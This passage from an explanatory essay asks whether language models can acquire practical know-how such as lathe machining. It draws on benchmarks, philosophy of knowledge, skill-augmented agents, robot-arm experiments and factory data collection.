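Missing shop records also can't explain every error. When Karvonen gave the brass part to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, its answer mentioned the risk of chatter, which Gemini had missed. But its plan put 2.2 inches of the part inside the collet and then cut the end to a finished length of 2.000 inches. The cut would have been 0.2 inches inside the collet. Someone who has never seen a lathe could find this mistake by subtracting.

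### Models no longer learn only from text

Many models also learn from images, but these help less if their captions rarely describe shape. Many captions give the location of a photograph, but few specify which side of a part has a flat on it.

Reinforcement learning can teach methods that no single document contains. Developers often use it to train step-by-step reasoning, which seems to help with altered puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared well-known probability problems with disguised versions. Accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average, and the models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did worst.

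Collins and Thorne accept that better training can improve models. They attribute sudden improvements to newly published answers or corrections made by hand. This explanation is plausible for a famous puzzle, but less so for gains on many unrelated tasks at once.

It is hard to find a reward for training models on physical work. A simulator can score thousands of machining plans, but a model trained on those scores will learn only the physics that the simulator includes. Karvonen reports that nearly all the machinists he has talked to complain about engineers who know the formulas and the design software but not what a real machine can do. He expects simulators to produce models with the same weakness.

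### A wrong answer doesn't always mean missing knowledge

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests included numbers that a model might try to calculate with. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected 54.8 per cent of the requests. The researchers kept requests that had already fooled a model, so failure rates in everyday use should be lower.

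Sometimes a model pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model then answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly, so the models had the knowledge but hadn't acted on it.

Wu and colleagues' evidence covers only part of the problem, though they conclude that suppressed knowledge explains all of it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 again about roughly a quarter of the cases it had failed. In most of the others, it had raised no objection and may not have known the fact.

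A right answer can be just as hard to interpret as a wrong one. In one condition from *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the model correctly recommended driving to the car wash in six of 20 attempts, but only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Another five answers mentioned it and still recommended walking.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

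Collins's own career offers some evidence of how far language alone can take someone. In the test he passed, one gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was his. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, he tried again with eight new questions, worth a maximum of 32 points in total. This time astronomers and social scientists answered too, and both specialists and outsiders marked the answers.

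| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

One reading of these results is that people can learn a great deal of practical judgement from talk. Collins and Evans reproduce an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that the noise in a small prototype was already low enough, and that the full-size detector would reach its target just by being longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same optical configuration as the full-size detector. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could add new noise, though he considered this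 a routine engineering problem. Collins had never built a detector, but he had seen where a rule might fail, which is the third of the five abilities.

The results also show that someone who can't do the work can pass a written test of it, although the test excluded mathematical questions, so Collins didn't face calculations he could not do. Who marks the test also matters, since the outside social scientists gave everyone nearly the same marks.

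Collins learned mainly from years of conversation, whereas a model learns mainly from recordings and text. The astronomer who did best in 2015 had relied on seminars, committee papers and popular articles, and the astronomers' average was well below Collins's score. This suggests that casual reading isn't enough, but a model reads far more than any astronomer can. Collins and Thorne accept that a model placed among physicists might pick up understanding from their talk, as Collins did, though it would lack a physicist's general training. So their objection is partly about what models have access to, which could change.

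Knowledge gained this way also goes out of date. In 2015, Collins thought he was right and the physicists were wrong about why one would build a detector underground. His answer had been correct ten years earlier but no longer was. A model whose training data ends before a change in practice can make the same mistake just as confidently.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject Ryle's distinction and argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises their account with the example of Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle. On their account, she knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". Stanley and Williamson need that last condition because a person can watch a swimmer, learn from an instructor that this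 is a way to swim, and still not know how to swim.

If Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, text might in principle convey it. A language model's lack of hands would not by itself rule this out, because they accept that a ski instructor can know how to do a stunt she can't perform herself.

The main reply to Stanley and Williamson is that their proposal depends entirely on the practical mode of presentation, which nobody has explained clearly. If it just means thinking about swimming as a skilled swimmer does, it renames the difference between the swimmer and the spectator without explaining it. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, argues that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

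Both sides can agree that the spectator doesn't know how to swim, so a test has to require more than a true description of the method. On Stanley and Williamson's account, what Hannah knows is a way for *her* to ride, so a test could also check whether a model adapts its method to the person and equipment. Going from 12 mm to 4 mm in one pass may work well on a shop's heavy lathe but badly on Lloyd's small hobby machine. A tester could ask a model to plan the same part for each lathe and see whether the plan changes.

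### What should happen when someone publishes the advice

The competing explanations lead to different predictions about a piece of shop advice that nobody has written down. Suppose someone publishes it, and testers hold back a second, equally difficult case that nobody has discussed in print.

| If the main obstacle is that... | Before publication | Published case, afterwards | Unpublished case, afterwards |
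|---|---|---|---|
| nobody had written the advice down | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| the model couldn't yet work it out, but newer models can | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| text can't convey the know-how | Fails | States the rule but misapplies it | Fails |
| the model knows the facts but doesn't apply them | Fails unless given a hint | May still need the hint | Fails unless given a hint |

Collins and Thorne make the first of these predictions. They expect models to handle the apocalypse puzzle a year or two after people start discussing it, and then to fail at the next truly new one. This prediction is hard to test because it is unclear what counts as truly new. If a model succeeds, a critic can always say that the question resembled something in print or that a developer had corrected the model by hand. Testers therefore need to choose the unpublished case before they see any results.

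A new puzzle can quickly become a published one, as the car wash question did. According to Jo, it began as a post on the social network Mastodon and drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. A programmer then turned it into a public benchmark.

The brass part suggests that publishing practical knowledge may not be enough for models to learn it. Karvonen's plan and his explanations of the errors have been online since April 2025, yet he saw almost no progress in the models he tried in 2026. One post may be too little text to affect a model's training, or the models may have been trained on it and still failed to track where the clamp is.

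## Does adding written know-how, tools or feedback close the gap?

A user can give a model published advice like Karvonen's along with the task, without waiting for training to absorb it. The user can also supply an exact three-dimensional file or a simulator. Each addition tests a possible cause of the model's errors. If advice fixes them, the model probably lacked knowledge. If an exact file fixes them, the model was misreading the picture. If a simulator fixes them, the model had no way to check its plan.

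### Procedures written by people who know the work

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 computer tasks from eight fields, first with only the instructions and then with a folder of "skills" as well. A skill is a written procedure for a type of task, sometimes with a script or a worked example. It could not contain the answer to the particular task, and the instructions didn't specify which skill to use. The study covered 18 combinations of model and agent software, and a program marked the results.

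The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the 14 tasks about industrial and physical systems, the rate rose from 23.9 to 39.6 per cent, eliminating about a fifth of failures. Natural science gained the most (28.8 points) and mathematics the least (9.7). Li, Liu et al. suggest that skills help most in fields whose procedures are rare in training text. This fits the idea that models lack knowledge nobody recorded.

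A typical written procedure would probably help less than this, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Some of the help also had little to do with know-how. For example, some of the most useful skills specified the file format that the marking program required. The agents did every task at a computer terminal, so even the industrial tasks involved no clamping or cutting.

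Procedures of standard length added 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. A page about slender parts may therefore help a model more than a machining handbook.

The skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The researchers read some of these attempts and found skills that prescribed one correct method without specifying when it applied, and agents that followed it even where a simpler method would have worked. A skill containing only the rule "support long bars with a tailstock" could cause the same problem with the brass rod. The rule for the 6 mm pin is safer because it includes its exception.

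### Procedures that models write for themselves

Advice can help by telling a model something new or by reminding it of something it knew but wasn't using. If reminders were all it needed, a model should also do better after writing its own procedure. Li, Liu and colleagues tried this with three of the combinations:

| Model | No procedures | Experts' procedures | Model's own procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
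| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The models did worse with their own procedures than with none, which suggests that the experts' versions contained information the models lacked. But agents also sometimes didn't open the procedures they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. Only some of the failures came from confidently wrong procedures. In Cho and colleagues' tutoring study, however, GPT-4o's answers improved when it used guidance it had written without seeing any expert replies.

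### Looking up machining facts

ARKNESS gives a language model facts about machining instead of procedures. In *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to break nine documents on computer-controlled machining into a knowledge graph of 4,329 short statements, each linking two things, such as a drill size and its diameter. For each question, ARKNESS finds the statements closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model.

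GPT-4o also wrote the test questions from the same documents. On multiple-choice questions about machining values, the graph raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a shop's own computer, from 36.7 to 58.3 per cent. GPT-4o scored 66.7 per cent on these questions without the graph, although Hoang and colleagues describe the small model as matching GPT-4o.

Some of the corrections were large. Without the graph, the small model gave the diameter of a number 82 drill as 0.820 inches. With the graph, it gave the correct figure of 0.0125 inches, which is about 65 times smaller. The model lacked a piece of textbook knowledge, and a table of drill sizes was enough to supply it.

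The test is less suited to measuring judgement. A slightly larger Llama model gave a speed of 50 to 300 feet per minute for drilling 4140, a common steel, depending on the drill and the finish. With the graph it gave 90, which was the expected answer because it is the figure in the source document. A machinist might prefer the range, because carbide drills can run much faster than steel ones.

### An exact shape and a way to check the plan

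The *MillBill* tests show that better vision alone does not close the gap. The frontier agents received the exact shape of every part and still made mistakes, mainly with coordinates and tool sizes.

Simulator feedback helped MillBill, mostly on the second attempt, which raised its score from 95.6 to 97.2 per cent. But the same small Qwen model scored only 7.9 per cent when it had to write its own code, even with two rounds of simulator feedback. In MillBill, the software traces each fault to a particular operation, and the model picks from a short list of corrections, such as a different tool or a shallower cut. A model writing its own code has to find and correct the faulty geometry itself, so feedback that a part is wrong may not be enough for it to fix the fault.

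### Know-how built into the software

CloudNC, a London company, sells software that programs metal-cutting machines. Its co-founder Theo Saville says working out how to make a part involves about 30 subproblems, including tool choice, heat, vibration and the limits of the machine's power. *Can AI help America make stuff again?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that CloudNC trained small AI models to solve one subproblem each and combined them with ordinary software. The system runs through hundreds or thousands of ways to make the part, discards the inefficient ones and writes the instructions for the machine.

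MSP Manufacturing, an aircraft-parts maker in Indiana, told Kahn that programming a certain kind of part now takes 22 minutes instead of 90. The software takes seven minutes, and a human programmer spends the other 15 refining the result. MSP doesn't let operators use the software until they have experience making a part on their own. These figures come from one satisfied customer, and Kahn gives no error rate.

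Such systems can produce good programs without giving a language model any know-how. MillBill's software scored 97.0 per cent with no language model. It starts from a standard order of work that someone who knew shop practice had to put into the software: first the surfaces that later measurements depend on, then roughing, finishing, holes and finally deburring.

A drill jig works in much the same way. It is a block with guide holes that lets an operator drill in the right places without measuring. The jig embodies the toolmaker's skill but is of little use for a part of another shape. Specialised software can likewise make know-how unnecessary for the jobs its builders anticipated. If a customer forbids a centre hole and the software has no setting for that, someone still has to notice the problem. At MSP, that would be the programmer who spends 15 minutes on the result.

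### Giving a model a robot arm

In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from five companies on robots, mostly in simulation. In one set of tasks, the model used a robot arm to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. It received camera images and force readings, and commanded each movement of the gripper. Success rates ranged from zero to 5.5 per cent, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best. Newer models generally got further before failing.

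The researchers then added visual aids one at a time. Depth maps and object labels made little difference. But Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when the model could point a cursor at part of the image and learn what was there and how far away it was. Much of its trouble was therefore in judging exactly where things were, rather than in knowing what to do.

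Adding a crosshair to the camera image had mixed results on a real four-legged robot. It helped Claude Opus 4.6 detect that the robot was drifting off course in a hallway. In another run, the model detected a small bin to the left of the crosshair and classified the path as clear, but the bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

The researchers also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a neural network already trained to turn images and instructions into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. All the language models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm directly, but none did as well as MolmoAct alone on the 40 standard tasks. Mythos Preview fell short because it overrode MolmoAct's movements too often.

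MolmoAct alone never succeeded on three new tasks, but Mythos Preview completed a significant share of them by correcting it. MolmoAct supplied the motor skill, and the language model detected when that skill was failing. The size of this benefit is uncertain because each model had only 36 attempts.

### Do models learn by trying?

Berman and colleagues found that models learn from practice, mostly over short periods. On simple control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, newer Claude models usually started no better than older ones but improved more on later attempts.

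In another task, models had to plan a robot's whole route along an L-shaped hallway from a map, with no camera to help correct it. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a harder course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even once after 20 practice runs. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

Practice helps less when the obvious approach can never work. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, Princeton, 2025) tested this with 51 simulated tasks in which a robot arm builds structures from cubes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash received the cubes' positions as text and could give commands such as "pick and place", so they didn't need to read images or control each joint. In the version with practice, a model had three tries at a task and kept notes between them.

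These agents solved over 90 per cent of the easy tasks on average, but the best one, which used Gemini, solved only two of the 27 hard ones. The researchers ran each test once because of the cost. They also report no human scores, so the results don't show how many people would have solved the hard tasks under the same conditions.

One hard task is to build a T by putting two cubes side by side on top of a third. The cubes are 40 mm wide, so each upper cube's centre of gravity lies exactly above an edge of the bottom cube, and the slightest push makes the upper cube fall off. The solution is to turn the bottom cube by 45 degrees. It then extends 28.3 mm from its centre beneath each upper cube instead of 20 mm, which puts each upper cube's centre of gravity 8.3 mm inside the nearest corner.

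Claude Opus 4.6 correctly noted that the overlap was marginal, but kept trying to place the cubes in the same way. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, describe this as a failure to explore. The agent always chose the action it expected to finish the task and never tried anything just to see what would happen. In another task, which required holding two cubes in the air at once, it planned to test a spot for an invisible support, although cubes it had already put there had come to rest on the ground.

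A machinist who doesn't know why a part keeps coming out tapered can cut a scrap bar at two speeds just to compare the results. The BuilderBench agents could explain the physics that made the T unstable but didn't run this kind of experiment. Developers have since released stronger models, and Anthropic's results suggest that newer ones make better use of failed attempts.

### Training on workshop records

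Another approach is to train a model on records of physical work. De Silva and colleagues had some success with this in maintenance, using questions made from written rules. Machining records are harder to find. Saville says every factory keeps its data to itself and almost none record failed approaches. CloudNC therefore runs its own 15-person factory in Essex, which collects data while making parts for paying customers.

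*CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised neural network on machining plans and tool movements. Fifty experts helped to select 800 good records from more than 2,000 real ones from laboratory machines, but the team kept all 800 for testing. The network trained on about 50,000 artificial examples generated by a program, so it learned from the program's rules rather than from machinists' work.

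The score measures how closely the metal removed matches the metal that should have been removed, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell from 0.90 on artificial examples to 0.81 on real ones. The share of unwanted metal left on the part rose from about 4 to 18 per cent. The test divides each part into 4 mm blocks, 200 times the 0.02 mm allowed on the brass pin, and does not account for cutting forces, wear or chatter.

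One comparison by Zhou and colleagues shows why a correct list of operations isn't enough. When they stopped giving the network's toolpath generator information about the metal already removed, the network still got about 83 per cent of the sequences of operations exactly right. But its toolpaths no longer accounted for the earlier cuts, and its score for the metal removed fell from 0.90 to 0.31.

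### Filming skilled workers

Companies are also collecting video of skilled work, mainly to train robots. The Indian Express' *‘I’m working in my own grave’* describes a technician at a textile factory in Nagpur who wears a camera on his forehead throughout his shift. The camera films him adjusting the tension on a loom and easing his grip as he frees a jammed machine without damaging the thread. He expects to lose his job because of the recordings. His managers told workers only that the filming would improve operations. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports similar filming with GoPro cameras.

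These videos can show things that no manual mentions, such as where a technician looks first. But a camera can't measure how hard he grips, and he needs the right grip to avoid damaging the thread. Egocentric-10K, a public collection of 10,000 hours of factory video, doesn't even include measurements of the workers' hand positions, according to *Zeva-Ego* (2026), a robot-training project that uses 4,439 of those hours.

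*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes one way around this, a system called EgoVLA that learns from people's wrist and finger positions, converts them into robot movements and then trains on a few robot demonstrations. The robot company Physical Intelligence argues that practice is necessary in any case, because instructions give even a human pupil only a starting point. Video may therefore help robots with the fifth ability, carrying out the work by hand, before it helps a language model write better plans. Video shows what the technician did, but seldom why he did it or what he decided against.

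### Why physical work is harder to train on than code

A rough calculation supports Karvonen's doubts about learning machining by trial and error. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 100,000 attempts. If each program takes a minute to test, 1,000 computers can finish in less than two hours, and a failed program costs almost nothing. Machining 100,000 parts at 20 minutes each would take 100 machines about two weeks of nonstop work.

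Two weeks is manageable, but the accidents may be too expensive. Kahn reports that mistakes in programming these machines can cost tens of thousands of dollars. If one attempt in a thousand did $10,000 worth of damage, the crashes in 100,000 attempts would cost a million dollars. A developer can avoid them by training in a simulator, though it leaves out some of the physics, or by paying a machinist to block dangerous plans.

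Errors that appear years later are harder to deal with. Hoang and colleagues warn that a wrong drill size or an outdated table of cutting speeds can leave a hidden defect that is found only when the part fails catastrophically. If an inspector measures only the part's dimensions, a plan that causes such a defect gets the same reward as a good one, and training may reinforce it for years before the first part breaks.

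Even then, someone has to work out whether the cause was the cutting speed, the metal or a user who overloaded the part, and the shop may no longer have a record of the setup. Software errors can also go unnoticed for years, but a programmer can usually run the same code again with the same input, which a machinist can't do with a piece of metal that has already been cut.
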